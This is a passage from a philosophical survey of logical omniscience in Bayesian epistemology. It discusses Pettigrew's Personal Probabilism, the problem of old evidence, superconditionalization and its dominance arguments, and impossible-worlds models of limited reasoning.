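Dogramaci reports that Williams, in comments on a draft, suggested two constraints on which possibilities a person may leave open. They might depend on what she has good reason to leave open, or on which logic she accepts, so that someone who accepts classical logic would be wrong to insist that a contradiction might be true. Williams conceded that constraints like these would keep his norm from solving the problem for remote theorems. Anyone who accepted classical logic and was confident of the axioms of arithmetic would also have to be confident of Fermat's Last Theorem.

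Pettigrew avoids that result because he does not assume that accepting classical logic rules out every world that violates it. But he does not settle exactly when a piece of reasoning rules out a world. Suppose the person calculates the digit and gets 7. If the calculation rules out the other nine answers, the norm requires her to be certain of 7, even though long calculations often contain mistakes. If the other answers remain open because she might have made a mistake, the norm still permits any credence in 7, including the 1/10 she began with.

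### Omniscience about one's own possibilities

Critics also worry that Personal Probabilism replaces one excessive demand with another. Requiring certainty in all tautologies seems too demanding because a tautology can be true at every logically possible world without a person's noticing. Personal Probabilism would seem too demanding for the same reason if a claim could be true at all her personally possible worlds without her noticing. Pettigrew denies that she could fail to notice. Such a claim is true at all these worlds only because her own thinking has ruled out the rest, and he holds that she cannot do this without realising it.

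That is convincing when a person rules out worlds through a single piece of reasoning, as when the student completes her truth table, but less convincing when she rules them out on many separate occasions. In the rugby example, three facts together exclude an English victory, and she may have learned them years apart. Few people would miss this, but it would be easier to miss if the exclusion depended on three hundred facts.

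Suppose she checks every step in a calculation of the digit of π, on different days and in no particular order, but never follows the calculation from start to finish. If each check rules out the worlds that violate that step, only worlds with the true digit remain, and the norm requires her to be certain of it. Yet she may have no idea what it is. Pettigrew could reply that the other worlds are not ruled out until she puts the steps together. But he models learning as removing worlds from a set, so the order and timing of the removals make no difference to which worlds remain.

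Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021) offers a theory better suited to such a person. It represents a single state of mind by a family of credence functions, each for a different condition of choice. Batches of obvious logical information become available to her as her attention shifts, so she could use each step when she attends to it without having all the steps available when someone asks her for the digit.

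Williams accepts that a person may know which worlds she has left open and still be unable to tell that some rival dominates her credences. The general proof that a dominating rival exists is non-constructive, so it does not show how to find one. Someone who doubts proofs of this kind might therefore break the norm and be unable, even in principle, to discover that she had. Williams still counts her irrational, because the usual methods for dealing with uncertainty will not work with her credences, whether or not she realises it. Pettigrew cannot give this answer so easily. He rejected the logically possible worlds on the ground that a person is not irrational if she cannot see, from her own perspective, that another option is better.

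Doubt about doxastic probabilism itself seems as reasonable as doubt about logic. Williams replies that a person can doubt the norm and still obey it. The norm restricts how she distributes her credence over worlds, but not what is true at those worlds, so she can give some credence to worlds at which doxastic probabilism is false. He has not found a convincing case in which the reasonable response to a dispute about the norm is to break it, though he allows that there may be one.

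### Whether accuracy can settle the choice of worlds

Dethier (2021), in *Accuracy, probabilism, and the insufficiency of the alethic*, argues that a concern for truth (an "alethic" concern) cannot by itself show which worlds matter. He criticizes the accuracy argument for logical omniscience, which works only if classical logic holds at every world considered. If we add just one world at which "A and not-A" is true, someone with a little credence in that contradiction may escape dominance.

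A defender of logical omniscience could reply that an inconsistent world could not have been actual, and so is irrelevant to accuracy. But many philosophers would say that whales could not have failed to be mammals either, even though people needed observation to discover that they are. If the defender excludes every world that could not have been actual, rationality also requires certainty that whales are mammals, whatever evidence a person has. Dethier finds this unacceptable, partly because it would require people to believe things that they admit their evidence does not support.

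We can know logic without observation, unlike the facts about whales. This difference concerns evidence rather than truth, so the defender needs a further premise, for example that even a person with no evidence should exclude every classically inconsistent world. Smithies, whom Dethier cites here, would supply such a premise, since he holds that logical truths justify belief in themselves. But then the accuracy argument gives no independent support to omniscience, because anyone who doubts Smithies's view can reject the argument's choice of worlds. Dethier thinks it can be rational to have some credence in a contradiction, though he does not defend this in the paper.

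He exempts Personal Probabilism from his criticism. But Pettigrew also relies on evidence to choose the worlds, since a person rules out a world by having the right kind of evidence against it. And once impossible worlds count, it becomes less clear what an inaccuracy measure measures. If the digit is 3, the score at a world where it is 7 is a distance from something that could not have been true.

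Dethier grants that Pettigrew can answer that the score measures how well a person is doing from her own point of view. But this answer fits poorly with Pettigrew's earlier view that accuracy is the only fundamental epistemic value. To keep that view, he has to explain in terms of accuracy why evidence matters. He sketches an account on which a person rules out worlds only by reliable processes, meaning processes that tend not to rule out the actual world. Such reliability is connected to truth, so the account would help with Dethier's problem, but Pettigrew offers it as only one way of filling in the theory.

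## Changing credences after learning a logical fact

When a person learns a logical fact, Personal Probabilism may require her to change her credences, but it usually permits many different changes. Bayesians have a more definite rule for learning from observation, called conditionalization. If a person becomes certain of E, her new credence in any claim X should be her old credence in "X and E" divided by her old credence in E. Someone already certain of every logical truth could not learn logic this way, because dividing by 1 changes nothing. But a student with credence 0.6 in an instance of Peirce's Law can conditionalize on it when her tutor tells her it is true.

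Pettigrew thinks this covers only some logical learning. The person who learned that C was "A or B" ruled out four worlds without having had a credence in any sentence stating that fact. He argues that a theory of logical learning must allow both conditionalizing on a sentence and ruling out worlds directly. He shows why with a case that philosophers of science have debated since 1980.

### Mercury's orbit

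Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the sun, shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein found that general relativity accounts for the shift, and this discovery strongly supported the theory. For a Bayesian, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if conditionalizing on E raises credence in H. The new credence is

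p(H | E) = p(H) × p(E | H) / p(E)

where p(E | H) is the credence in E given H. Einstein was already certain of the shift, so p(E) and p(E | H) were both 1, and the formula just returns p(H). Clark Glymour raised this difficulty in 1980, and philosophers call it the problem of old evidence.

Garber argues in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience* that confidence rises in such cases because of the discovery that the hypothesis entails the evidence. He first considers a simple model in which a person who learns that H entails E raises her credence in E given H to 1, and then adjusts her other credences until they are coherent again. But Einstein's credence in the shift given the theory was already 1, so he would have had nothing to adjust. The model also doesn't determine how her credence in H should change when E is new, because she can restore coherence by raising it, lowering it or leaving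 it alone.

Pettigrew makes the point about Einstein in terms of worlds. If Einstein has credences only in H and E, there are four worlds, one for each combination of truth values. Learning that H entails E rules out the world where H is true and E is false, but Einstein already gave that world zero credence.

Garber's own solution is to treat "H entails E" as a further sentence with its own credence. He compares the Bayesian framework to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter for the problem at hand. The calculator does not represent the inner structure of these sentences, so any assignment of truth values to them counts as a possible state of the world. To make "entails" behave like entailment, Garber requires credence zero in the combination of H, "H entails E" and not-E. He proves that credences in nearly all sentences of the form "A entails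 B" can still lie strictly between 0 and 1, and that learning such a sentence can raise credence in H when E is already certain.

For example, suppose a physicist is certain of E and divides her credence as follows.

| | "H entails E" is true | "H entails E" is false |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| H is false | 0.25 | 0.45 |

An agent who doesn't know whether a theory H entails the old evidence E has credence 0.50 that it does. Her credence in H is 0.30, of which 0.25 is credence that H is true and entails E, and 0.05 is credence that H is true and doesn't entail E. When she learns that H entails E, her credence in H rises to 0.25/0.50 = 0.50. If the 0.25 and 0.05 were swapped and her credence in the entailment were still 0.50, her credence in H would fall to 0.05/0.50 = 0.10. Garber's theorem therefore shows that old evidence can confirm a theory when an agent learns that the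 theory entails it, but the theorem doesn't show in which cases this happens.

Garber's constraint assumes that the physicist understands the word "entails". Pettigrew imagines someone who has credences in H, E and "H entails E" but does not yet see how the third sentence relates to the other two, so all eight combinations of truth values are open to her. When she grasps what the third sentence means, she should rule out only the combination in which H and "H entails E" are true and E is false. She cannot do so by conditionalizing, because none of the sentences she has credences in is false in that combination and true in the other seven. Adding a sentence that describes the combination would only postpone the problem. It would create new combinations, including some in which the added sentence's truth value does not fit those of its parts, and she would have to rule these out first.

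### Later versions of Garber's solution

Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, gives conditions under which learning that a hypothesis H entails the evidence E raises credence in H. Richard Jeffrey had proposed some in 1983, including that a person should not become less confident in H on learning that it entails either E or not-E, without learning which. Sprenger objects that a theory's making definite predictions is a reason to investigate it, but not to think it true.

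He replaces the scientist's actual credences with those of someone who understands the theory but reasons imperfectly and does not know the full record of observations. For this person E is not yet certain. Sprenger writes R for "H entails E" and assumes three things:

1. Given H and R, E is certain.
2. Given that H is false, R makes no difference to the probability of E, which is above 0.
3. Given H without R, E is not too probable. (If R is at least as probable given H as given not-H, any probability below 1 is low enough.)

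He defends the second assumption with a story about Steven, who has had to cancel a ski trip. If Steven mentions that he would have bought a winter jacket for the trip, we have no reason to change our credence that he will buy one. These assumptions imply that H is more probable given E and R than given E alone. Suppose H has probability 0.3, and R has probability 0.5 whether or not H is true. Let E have probability 0.4 if H is true and R is false, and 0.2 if H is false. Then the probability of H is 0.60 given E and about 0.68 given both E and R.

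Also in 2015, Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson replaced entailment with the weaker claim that H adequately explains E. They derived the rise in credence from comparisons of H's probability in cases where H, or its best rival, does or does not explain E. Kinney (2019) accepts Garber's solution for the sake of argument but rejects both extensions of it to non-deductive explanations.

Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, objects that the task was to explain how an insight raised the confidence of scientists who already knew E, and that the credences of an imaginary person who does not know E cannot explain this. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues more broadly that no solution of Garber's kind can work and that classical Bayesianism can solve the problem without one. Much of this dispute is about what it takes for evidence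 to support a theory. Pettigrew needs only the narrower claim that a person can have a credence in an entailment and change her other credences when she learns that it holds.

### The rule

Pettigrew's rule for both kinds of learning is superconditionalization. Roughly, a person removes the worlds she has ruled out and rescales the weights of the rest to sum to 1.

To state it exactly, divide her personally possible worlds into groups E₁, …, Eₖ, one for each thing she might learn. A plan assigns new credences cᵢ to each group Eᵢ. It obeys the rule if there are weights λ_w, none negative and together summing to 1, that satisfy two equations for every claim X in which she has a credence:

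c(X) = Σ λ_w · v_w(X), summed over all her worlds

cᵢ(X) = Σ λ_w · v_w(X) / Σ λ_w, with both sums over the worlds in Eᵢ

As before, v_w(X) is 1 if X is true at w and 0 if it is false. The second equation applies only when the worlds in Eᵢ have some weight.

In Pettigrew's example, a person has credence 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in C, which she knows is "A or B". She assigns no credence to the sentence "A and B", but she is about to construct a truth table to find out whether A and B are both true. Only one set of weights yields her credences. The accompanying table gives these weights before and after she learns that A and B are not both true.

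| World | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 2/12 | 0 |
| only A true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| only B true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| neither true | 3/12 | 3/10 |

Her new credences are 1/10 in A, 3/5 in B and 7/10 in "A or B". Personal Probabilism alone requires only that her credence in "A or B" be the sum of the other two. Superconditionalization also preserves the proportions among the remaining worlds, so the world where only B is true still has six times the weight of the world where only A is true. Her credence in A falls the most because two thirds of it came from the world she ruled out.

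The rule is much less definite when several sets of weights yield the same credences. Suppose the person with credence 0.5 in A, 0.5 in B and 0.4 in C learns that C is "A or B". The table shows three sets of weights that fit her original credences, and what each leads to.

| Weights before she learns what C is | New credence in A | In B | In C |
|---|---|---|---|
| as if the three sentences were independent | 4/9 | 4/9 | 2/3 |
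| 0.4 on all true, 0.5 on all false, 0.1 on only C false | 4/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| 0.4 on only B false, 0.5 on only B true, 0.1 on only A true | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row she becomes certain that A is true and B is false, just from learning what C means. The rule permits this because the only world with any weight that fits the new information is the one where A and C are true and B is false. Pettigrew acknowledges that the weights may not be unique. But she has credences only in the three sentences, not in the eight worlds, so nothing in her state of mind favours one row over another. Garber rejected his first model partly because it allowed credence in H to move in any direction, and superconditionalization has the same weakness in cases like this.

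The idea of ruling out worlds that no sentence describes appeared earlier in work on perception. Jeffrey studied perceptual experiences that teach a person something she cannot fully express with the claims in which she has credences, and he proposed a separate updating rule for them. Bas van Fraassen later showed that, under certain conditions, following Jeffrey's rule amounts to learning a proposition in which the person previously had no credence.

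### Why a plan should obey the rule

Some arguments for conditionalization rest on the premise that a person should choose the plan she expects to work out best. These arguments cannot support superconditionalization, because someone with credences only in A, B and C lacks the credences in worlds needed to calculate that expectation. Pettigrew instead extends the two dominance arguments for probabilism to cover a person's present credences and her plan together.

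In the betting version, a bookie offers her one set of bets now and another after she learns one of the Eᵢ. Her credences and plan are incoherent if she would accept all the bets and lose money at every world in Eᵢ, whichever Eᵢ she learns. In the accuracy version, her total inaccuracy at a world in Eᵢ is the inaccuracy there of her present credences plus that of the credences she plans to adopt on learning Eᵢ. A pair of credences and plan is dominated if another pair has a lower total at every world. Pettigrew proves that a pair avoids both faults if and only if it satisfies superconditionalization. His accuracy theorem covers the same inaccuracy measures as the argument for probabilism.

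The proof reduces the problem about two times to the earlier problem about one time by combining her present credences and all her planned credences into a single list. In the truth-table example, the list has nine numbers, three for the present and three for each of the two things she might learn. The proof then makes a corresponding list for each world by replacing her present credences with the truth values at that world. It does the same with the credences she would adopt on learning the Eᵢ that contains the world, and leaves the credences planned for other cases unchanged.

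Her plan obeys the rule exactly when her own list is a weighted average of the lists for the worlds. In the part of the list that gives her planned credences cᵢ, worlds outside Eᵢ contribute cᵢ to the average, and worlds inside Eᵢ contribute their truth values. The average can therefore equal cᵢ only if the truth values inside Eᵢ average to cᵢ, as the second equation requires.

The geometry of the one-time theorem then applies to these longer lists. Her list and the world's list contain the same planned credences for other cases, so the bets on those credences cancel. In the accuracy version, the point that is closer than her list to every world's list represents a better combination of present credences and plan.

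### Becoming certain of something false

Pettigrew's theorems compare plans only at worlds where what the person learns is true. Staffel and De Bona (2023), in *An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization*, point out that people also become certain of logical and empirical falsehoods. Pettigrew allows for this, but his argument leaves out what happens to them at the worlds they have wrongly excluded.

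Their example has a person with credence 0.8 in E and 0.4 in "X and E". Conditionalizing on E would give her a credence of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 in X. Suppose she plans to have 0.4 instead. A bookie can offer her three bets at prices she considers fair:

1. Now, she pays $0.40 for a bet that returns $1 if X and E are both true.
2. Now, she pays $0.08 for a bet that returns $0.40 if E is false.
3. Later, if she has become certain of E, she receives $0.40 for a bet on which she must pay $1 if X is true.

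The table gives her total if she becomes certain of E, whether or not it is true.

| World | Total from the three bets |
|---|---|
| E true, X true | −$0.08 |
| E true, X false | −$0.08 |
| E false, X true | −$0.68 |
| E false, X false | +$0.32 |

If E is true, she is sure to lose 8 cents. But if she and the bookie are both mistaken about E, she gains 32 cents when X is false, so these bets do not guarantee a loss. Michael Rescorla had already solved this problem for empirical learning in 2020 by making the third bet conditional on E. If E is false, the bookie calls that bet off, so she loses 8 cents in all four cases.

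For personally possible worlds, Staffel and De Bona rely on a reflection principle that Pettigrew had defended in a separate paper. It requires a person's present credences to be a weighted average of the credences she might have later. In the example, her present credence in E is 0.8, and she will become certain of either E or its negation, so the first case must have a weight of 0.8. Her planned credence in "X and E" is 0.4 in that case and 0 in the other, so the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, but her present credence is 0.4. If she had planned to conditionalize, her planned credence in the first case would have been 0.5, and the average would have been 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, as the principle requires.

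A bookie can exploit the gap between 0.32 and 0.40 whatever the agent learns. The bookie offers her a contract that pays its holder $1 if X and E are both true but costs the holder $0.40 if E is true. She now values it at 0.40 − 0.8 × 0.40 = $0.08. Later it will be worth nothing to her, whether she has become certain of E or of its negation. So she will buy it for 8 cents and later give it back for nothing, losing 8 cents even if her certainty was mistaken.

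Staffel and De Bona prove that this holds generally. Credences that violate the reflection principle expose her to a sure loss and to accuracy dominance at every combination of a world and a possible set of later credences, while credences that satisfy it expose her to neither.

The reflection principle does not imply superconditionalization by itself, because a person who planned to keep her present credences whatever happened would satisfy the principle. Staffel and De Bona therefore add the assumption that each set of planned credences is compatible with certainty in what she would have learned. Then only the credences planned for Eᵢ can give any weight to the worlds in Eᵢ. If she averages all her planned credences, removes the worlds outside Eᵢ and rescales, she gets back the credences she planned for Eᵢ, as superconditionalization requires.

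A reviewer of Staffel and De Bona's paper questioned whether a rational person needs an argument about worlds she has excluded, if rationality depends on her own perspective. They reply that a sensible person expects to be certain of a falsehood now and then, though she can't tell which of her certainties is false, so she may wonder whether she should always update on what she becomes certain of. Their reply is persuasive because she plans how to update before she learns anything, when she still considers possible the worlds she may later exclude by mistake. Pettigrew's argument shows only that the plan will look right to her afterwards.

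### The tree swing

Removing the assumption of truth makes the rule very permissive. Staffel and De Bona describe a father, Bob, who wants to hang a swing from a tree and calculates whether the tree is strong enough. The calculation is well within his abilities, but he makes a mistake and wrongly concludes that the swing is safe. Under superconditionalization, he should update on the faulty result and become confident that he can put up the swing. Staffel and De Bona discuss five ways of responding.

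One response is to accept the result completely. The rule describes what is rational from Bob's perspective, and from his perspective the swing is safe. In a parallel case, Bob knows that swings are safe in one species of tree but not in another, and an expert who has mixed up the two tells him that his tree is the safe kind. Few people would call him irrational for relying on the expert, and on this view he is no more irrational for relying on his own mistaken sum.

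Another option is to accept the rule but add separate standards for what people update on. Someone who believes he is the pope should infer that he is Catholic, but we can still ask whether he should have believed he was the pope. Staffel and De Bona note that ordinary Bayesians need such standards too, because conditionalizing on a lucky guess breaks none of their rules. If Bob's slip was subtle, it may or may not be excusable, depending on how strict the standards are.

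Bayesians could also reinterpret the theory as a description of how people reason. This would suit those who agree with Dogramaci that nobody can break Personal Probabilism, because we can always attribute more open possibilities to a person. Staffel and De Bona answer that a theory flexible enough to fit any credences would be useless as a description, because it makes no predictions. They also doubt that the theory is so flexible when people learn something. Suppose Dogramaci's person, who has credence 1/2 in snow, 1/2 in rain and 3/4 in "rain or snow", learns that it is snowing. Worlds where "rain or snow" is false have a total weight of 1/4, so they make up at most half of the weight on snow. Her new credence in "rain or snow" must therefore be at least 1/2, whichever worlds she had left open. An interpreter could defend a drop to 1/4 only by changing the credences he first attributed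 to her, or by claiming that she learned more than that it was snowing.

Those who reject the result can refuse to replace logically possible worlds with personally possible ones. On this view, Bayesian theory describes which attitudes a person's evidence supports, whether or not she has worked this out, and is not meant to represent the steps of her reasoning. Bob's evidence and arithmetic together support the conclusion that the swing is unsafe, so his update was irrational, although his trust in the mistaken expert can still be rational. This view is close to Smithies's account of propositional justification, and it has the same difficulty explaining how a calculation nobody has done can support a belief.

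Finally, some philosophers who put knowledge at the centre of epistemology hold that people should update only on truths. They can say that Bob has broken a norm, though he may have an excuse. Staffel and De Bona reply that Pettigrew's argument does not help these philosophers, since it too allows people to update on falsehoods. These philosophers would have to supplement the rule with a separate ban on doing so.

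Staffel and De Bona find the descriptive reading and the insistence on truth unsatisfactory and leave their readers to choose among the other three. Supplementing the rule fits best with Pettigrew's theory, which doesn't specify when a piece of reasoning rules out a world. He suggests at one point that any generally reliable process can do so, in which case Bob's arithmetic may qualify even when he makes a mistake. Supplementing the rule also avoids a problem with accepting the result completely. As Staffel and De Bona note, if we accept it completely, we can't say that a person who has reasoned badly should correct his starting point instead of drawing further conclusions from it.

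### A digit calculated and a digit reported

Suppose the person with credence 1/10 in each possible value of the digit of π calculates the digit, gets 7 and so rules out the other nine values. Superconditionalization then requires her to be certain of 7, even if she made a mistake and the digit is 3. She is in the same position as Bob.

The result is also the same if a colleague tells her the digit and she treats that as settling the matter. On Pettigrew's account, testimony may justify her certainty better or worse than calculation would, but this doesn't affect how she should update.

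She may instead think that the colleague could be wrong. In that case what she learns is only that the colleague reported a 7, and her worlds have to specify both the digit and the report. Suppose she thinks that the colleague gets the digit right 90% of the time and is equally likely to make each of the nine possible mistakes. The worlds with a report of 7 then have the following weights:

- 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the world where the digit is 7
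- 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for the nine worlds where it is something else

Rescaling gives her a credence of 0.9 in 7 and about 0.011 in each of the other answers. Personal Probabilism alone would have allowed any credence in 7. If she doubted the reliability of her own calculation, she could treat its output the same way.

Whether she may stop at 0.9 thus depends on what she takes herself to have learned. If she describes the possible lessons as "the digit is 0", "the digit is 1" and so on, a plan to stop at 0.9 is dominated, by Pettigrew's argument. At worlds where the colleague is right, her later credences would have a Brier score of about 0.011, and certainty would score 0. Staffel and De Bona also count worlds where the colleague is wrong, at which certainty scores 2 and the cautious credences score about 1.79. The cautious plan also satisfies their reflection principle, since her credence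 in each answer averages 1/10 over the ten possible reports. Only their added assumption that she will be certain of what she has learned could exclude it. Their theorem therefore covers how she should update once she is certain, but not whether the colleague's word should make her certain.

The colleague might tell her only that the digit is odd. Even if she had not assigned that claim a credence, she can rule out the five even answers, which leaves a credence of 1/5 in each odd one. But if she began with 1/2 in the answer 7 and 1/18 in each of the others, the same rule gives her a credence of 9/13, or about 0.69, in 7. And if her only credence was 1/10 in the claim that the digit is 7, the rule permits any new credence from 1/10 to 1, depending on how she divides the other 9/10 between odd and even answers.

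## Impossible worlds and limits on the number of reasoning steps

Superconditionalization is a rule for updating once a person has ruled out some worlds, but it doesn't specify how much she could work out by reasoning. Pettigrew also sets no limit on the worlds she may leave open, so she could be unsure of even the simplest inference. Philosophers who want to require more of her have looked for ways to restrict which impossible worlds she may leave open. An impossible world is a representation of how things might be that breaks the laws of logic, and the simplest way to describe one is to list the sentences that are true there.

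Jaakko Hintikka used impossible worlds in a theory of belief in 1975. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, apply his idea to credences. As in Personal Probabilism, a person's credence in a sentence is the total weight of her open worlds at which it is true. She can be certain of the axioms of arithmetic and unsure of a digit of π, because some of her worlds contain the axioms together with a wrong digit. How much logic her credences have to respect depends on which sets of sentences count as worlds. Skipper and Bjerring consider three ways of deciding which sets count and reject them all.

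### Weaker logic, no logic or obvious logic

One could require impossible worlds to obey a logic weaker than classical logic, such as intuitionistic logic, which drops the law of excluded middle. An agent could then be less confident in some of a claim's classical consequences than in the claim itself, but never less confident in its intuitionistic consequences, and nobody knows all of those either. Anyone certain of the axioms would still have to be certain of the digit of π, because calculating it takes a finite series of elementary steps, all of which intuitionistic logic accepts. Garber's model has a similar defect. Ellery Eells pointed out in 1985 that even the small language of Garber's scientist contains tautologies too complex for her to recognise, yet the model requires her to be certain of them. Skipper and Bjerring add that people fall short of logical omniscience because they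 have limited resources for reasoning, not because they use an unusual logic or a small language.

At the other extreme, any set of sentences might count as a world. Elliott (2017), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, shows how to produce almost any credences this way. Suppose someone has credence 0.9 in "it is sunny and windy" but only 0.5 in "it is sunny". We get these credences by putting a weight of 0.5 on a world where both sentences are true, 0.4 on a world where only "it is sunny and windy" is true, and 0.1 on a world where neither is. The model can therefore represent a person with no grasp of logic, but it cannot explain what is wrong with her credences.

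It is not a workable compromise to require worlds to obey only the inferences that any competent person can see, such as the one from "A and B" to A, because those inferences, chained together, give all of logic.

### The collapse

Suppose that a world obeys every obvious rule of inference, and that it contains some premises but lacks a conclusion that follows from them.

1. Some proof leads from the premises to the conclusion, and each of its lines is either a premise or follows from earlier lines by an obvious rule.
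2. The world contains the premises but lacks the last line, so there is a first line that it lacks.
3. That line is not a premise, so it follows by an obvious rule from earlier lines, all of which the world contains.
4. So the world breaks an obvious rule, which contradicts the assumption.

If the rules of some complete proof system count as obvious, then a world that obeys every obvious rule obeys all of logic, even though "obvious" is vague.

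Elga and Rayo state the argument in terms of credences, without mentioning worlds. They consider a chain of sentences A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ in which each obviously entails the next. If credence never falls across an obvious entailment, then c(A₁) ≤ c(A₂) ≤ … ≤ c(Aₙ), so credence in the last sentence must be at least as high as credence in the first, however long the chain is.

This version requires that credence never fall, even slightly. If a person's credence could drop by 0.001 at each step, a thousand-step proof could take it from 1 to 0. Allowing such drops would avoid the collapse, but it would also permit someone to have credence 0.9 in "it is sunny and windy" and 0.899 in "it is sunny", which is a tiny mistake but the same kind as before.

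A more modest proposal is to exclude only worlds that contain an obvious contradiction. In *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* (2013), Bjerring calls a set of sentences blatantly inconsistent if a person can reach a contradiction from it in at most one step, and subtly inconsistent if reaching one takes more steps. He hoped to model people who always rule out blatantly inconsistent worlds but may miss subtly inconsistent ones. He proved that this is impossible if worlds are maximal, meaning that each world contains either the sentence or its negation for every sentence of the language.

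One of his examples shows why. The set containing A, B, "if A then (if B then C)" and not-C is subtly inconsistent, because reaching a contradiction takes two applications of modus ponens. But a maximal world that contains these four sentences is blatantly inconsistent, because it also contains either "if B then C" or its negation. If it contains "if B then C", B gives C in one step, which contradicts not-C. If it contains the negation, A and the longer conditional give "if B then C" in one step, which contradicts that negation.

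The general proof uses a language built from "not" and "if … then". Suppose that a maximal world meets two conditions:

- It never contains both a sentence and its negation.
- It contains "if A then B" exactly when it lacks A or contains B.

Such a world is consistent. If we count a simple sentence as true exactly when the world contains it, and then work up from shorter sentences to longer ones, every sentence in the world turns out true. An inconsistent maximal world must therefore break one of the conditions. It contains A and not-A; or A, "if A then B" and not-B; or the negation of "if A then B" along with either not-A or B. Bjerring assumes a rule for inferring A and not-B from the negated conditional in one step, so each case yields a contradiction within one step. With other standard rules, it may take a few more.

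This result does not apply to partial worlds, which leave some sentences undecided. The set of four sentences is itself such a world. Bjerring leaves open whether partial worlds could provide a solution, but he doubts that all of them are suitable. A world that contains only "A and B" lacks even "if A then A", which any competent person accepts. The first argument still applies to partial worlds, because it does not assume that worlds are maximal. Mark Jago and others have found similar collapses in work on knowledge, decisions and meaning.

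### Entailment within n steps

Skipper and Bjerring accept the collapse. They count any inconsistent or incomplete set of sentences as an impossible world and place no logical restrictions on a person's present credences. Instead, they represent her competence by the credences she could reach through reasoning. Bjerring and Skipper had already used this approach for all-or-nothing belief in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*.

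In the model, the agent has a set of inference rules and a number n that measures her cognitive resources. A set of premises n-entails a sentence if she can infer the sentence from them with at most n applications of the rules. For example, if her only rule allows her to infer either part of a conjunction, then "(A and B) and (A and B)" 1-entails "A and B", which 1-entails A. But the first sentence does not 1-entail A, because inferring A from it takes two steps. So n-entailment, unlike ordinary entailment, is not transitive, and the model can treat each step of a long proof as easy without treating the whole proof as easy.

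If n is 0, she can infer nothing new. As n grows without limit, n-entailment becomes ordinary entailment, provided her rules form a complete system of classical logic.

Reasoning adds sentences to the agent's worlds. An n-expansion of an impossible world is another impossible world that contains everything in the original and adds only sentences that the original n-entails. For example, a world that contains "if A then B" and not-B has a 1-expansion that adds not-A and another that adds "not-B or C", since she might follow either line of thought. A logically possible world already contains all its consequences, so its only expansion is itself. When the agent reasons for n steps, she replaces each world with one of its n-expansions, which keeps the probability of the original.

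The number n limits only how many steps the agent takes to reach each new sentence, so a single 1-expansion may include thousands of conclusions, as long as each is one step away. So n measures the depth of her reasoning better than it measures her total effort.

Skipper and Bjerring prove three main theorems, one of them about conditional credence. The other two are:

- **Preservation.** If A n-entails B and her credence in A is x, then some n-step course of reasoning gives her a credence of at least x in B.
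- **Certainty.** If she can derive A from no premises within n steps, then some n-step course of reasoning gives her credence 1 in A.

They prove the first by adding B to every impossible world that contains A. Her credence in B may exceed x because B may also be true at worlds that lack A. They prove the second by adding A to every impossible world.

A small case shows how the model works. Suppose that a person leaves two worlds open and has modus ponens among her rules.

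| Probability | True there now | True there after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | p, "if p then q" | p, "if p then q", q |
| 0.3 | p | p |

Suppose an agent gives probability 0.7 to a world that contains p and "if p then q", and 0.3 to a world that contains p but not the conditional. Neither world contains q, so her credence is 1 in p, 0.7 in the conditional and 0 in q. One step of reasoning adds q to the first world, which raises her credence in q to 0.7. She cannot raise it further by modus ponens, because the second world lacks the conditional.

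The preservation theorem does not cover this case, because q follows from two sentences together but from neither alone. But the same reasoning gives a rule for two premises. If her credences in the premises are a and b, the worlds that lack the first have a total probability of 1 − a, and the worlds that lack the second have 1 − b. The worlds that contain both therefore have a total probability of at least a + b − 1, and she can raise her credence in the conclusion to at least that value. Here that is 1 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.7.

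### Conditional credence

The usual formula for credence in A given B divides credence in "A and B" by credence in B. It fails here because an impossible world can contain A and B without containing "A and B". After the step of reasoning in the table, q is true at every world where "if p then q" is true, so her credence in q given the conditional should be 1. But neither world contains the conjunction of q and the conditional, so the formula gives 0/0.7 = 0.

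Skipper and Bjerring instead define the credence in A given B as the total probability of the worlds where A and B are both true, divided by the total probability of the worlds where B is true. In the example, this gives 0/0.7 = 0 before the step and 0.7/0.7 = 1 afterwards. Bayes' theorem still holds under this definition. They also prove that if A n-entails B, some n-step course of reasoning gives the agent credence 1 in B given A.

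### Being able to infer and having to

In 2019 Berto and Jago objected that the model describes what a person can infer, whereas a theory of rationality should specify what she ought to infer. The model can also describe what holds after every possible n-step course of reasoning, but this doesn't capture what she ought to infer either, because doing nothing counts as one of these courses. Her credence in a sentence is therefore guaranteed to be x after n steps only if it is x already.

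Skipper and Bjerring reply that the model can at least limit what we may demand of people, if they are never obliged to do what they cannot. They also doubt that a formal theory should specify which inferences to make. Like Dogramaci, they cite Harman's warning about cluttering the mind. They compare inference to gathering evidence, where nobody expects to use formal epistemology to decide which facts are worth collecting. Whether a particular inference is worth the effort depends on its benefits and drawbacks.

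The comparison with evidence is fair for conclusions a person has never considered. It is less convincing for someone who has credence 0.9 in "it is sunny and windy" and 0.5 in "it is sunny". She is already thinking about both, so she has no clutter to avoid. Skipper and Bjerring can point out that she could correct herself in one step, but under their model she is not wrong to leave her credences as they are. Their complaint about unrestricted worlds therefore still applies to her present credences.

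### What a credence attaches to

In Skipper and Bjerring's model, credences attach to sentences. Probability theory usually attaches them to sets of worlds, and requires that a person who has credences in two sets also has credences in their complements and their overlap. Elliott argues that this requirement causes a problem if impossible worlds are unrestricted. The complement of the set of worlds where "the digit is 7" is true contains every world where that sentence is not true, including some where "the digit is not 7" is not true either. No sentence is true in exactly those worlds, because every sentence is true in some world where "the digit is 7" is also true. At least half of the sets in which the person has credences would therefore not be expressed by any sentence, even in an ideal language that can express all her thoughts.

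We could avoid this by restricting the worlds so that complements and overlaps always match some sentence. Given modest assumptions, the only natural way to do so is to make "not" and "and" behave classically at every world. But then the person is infallible about the large part of logic that these two words can express.

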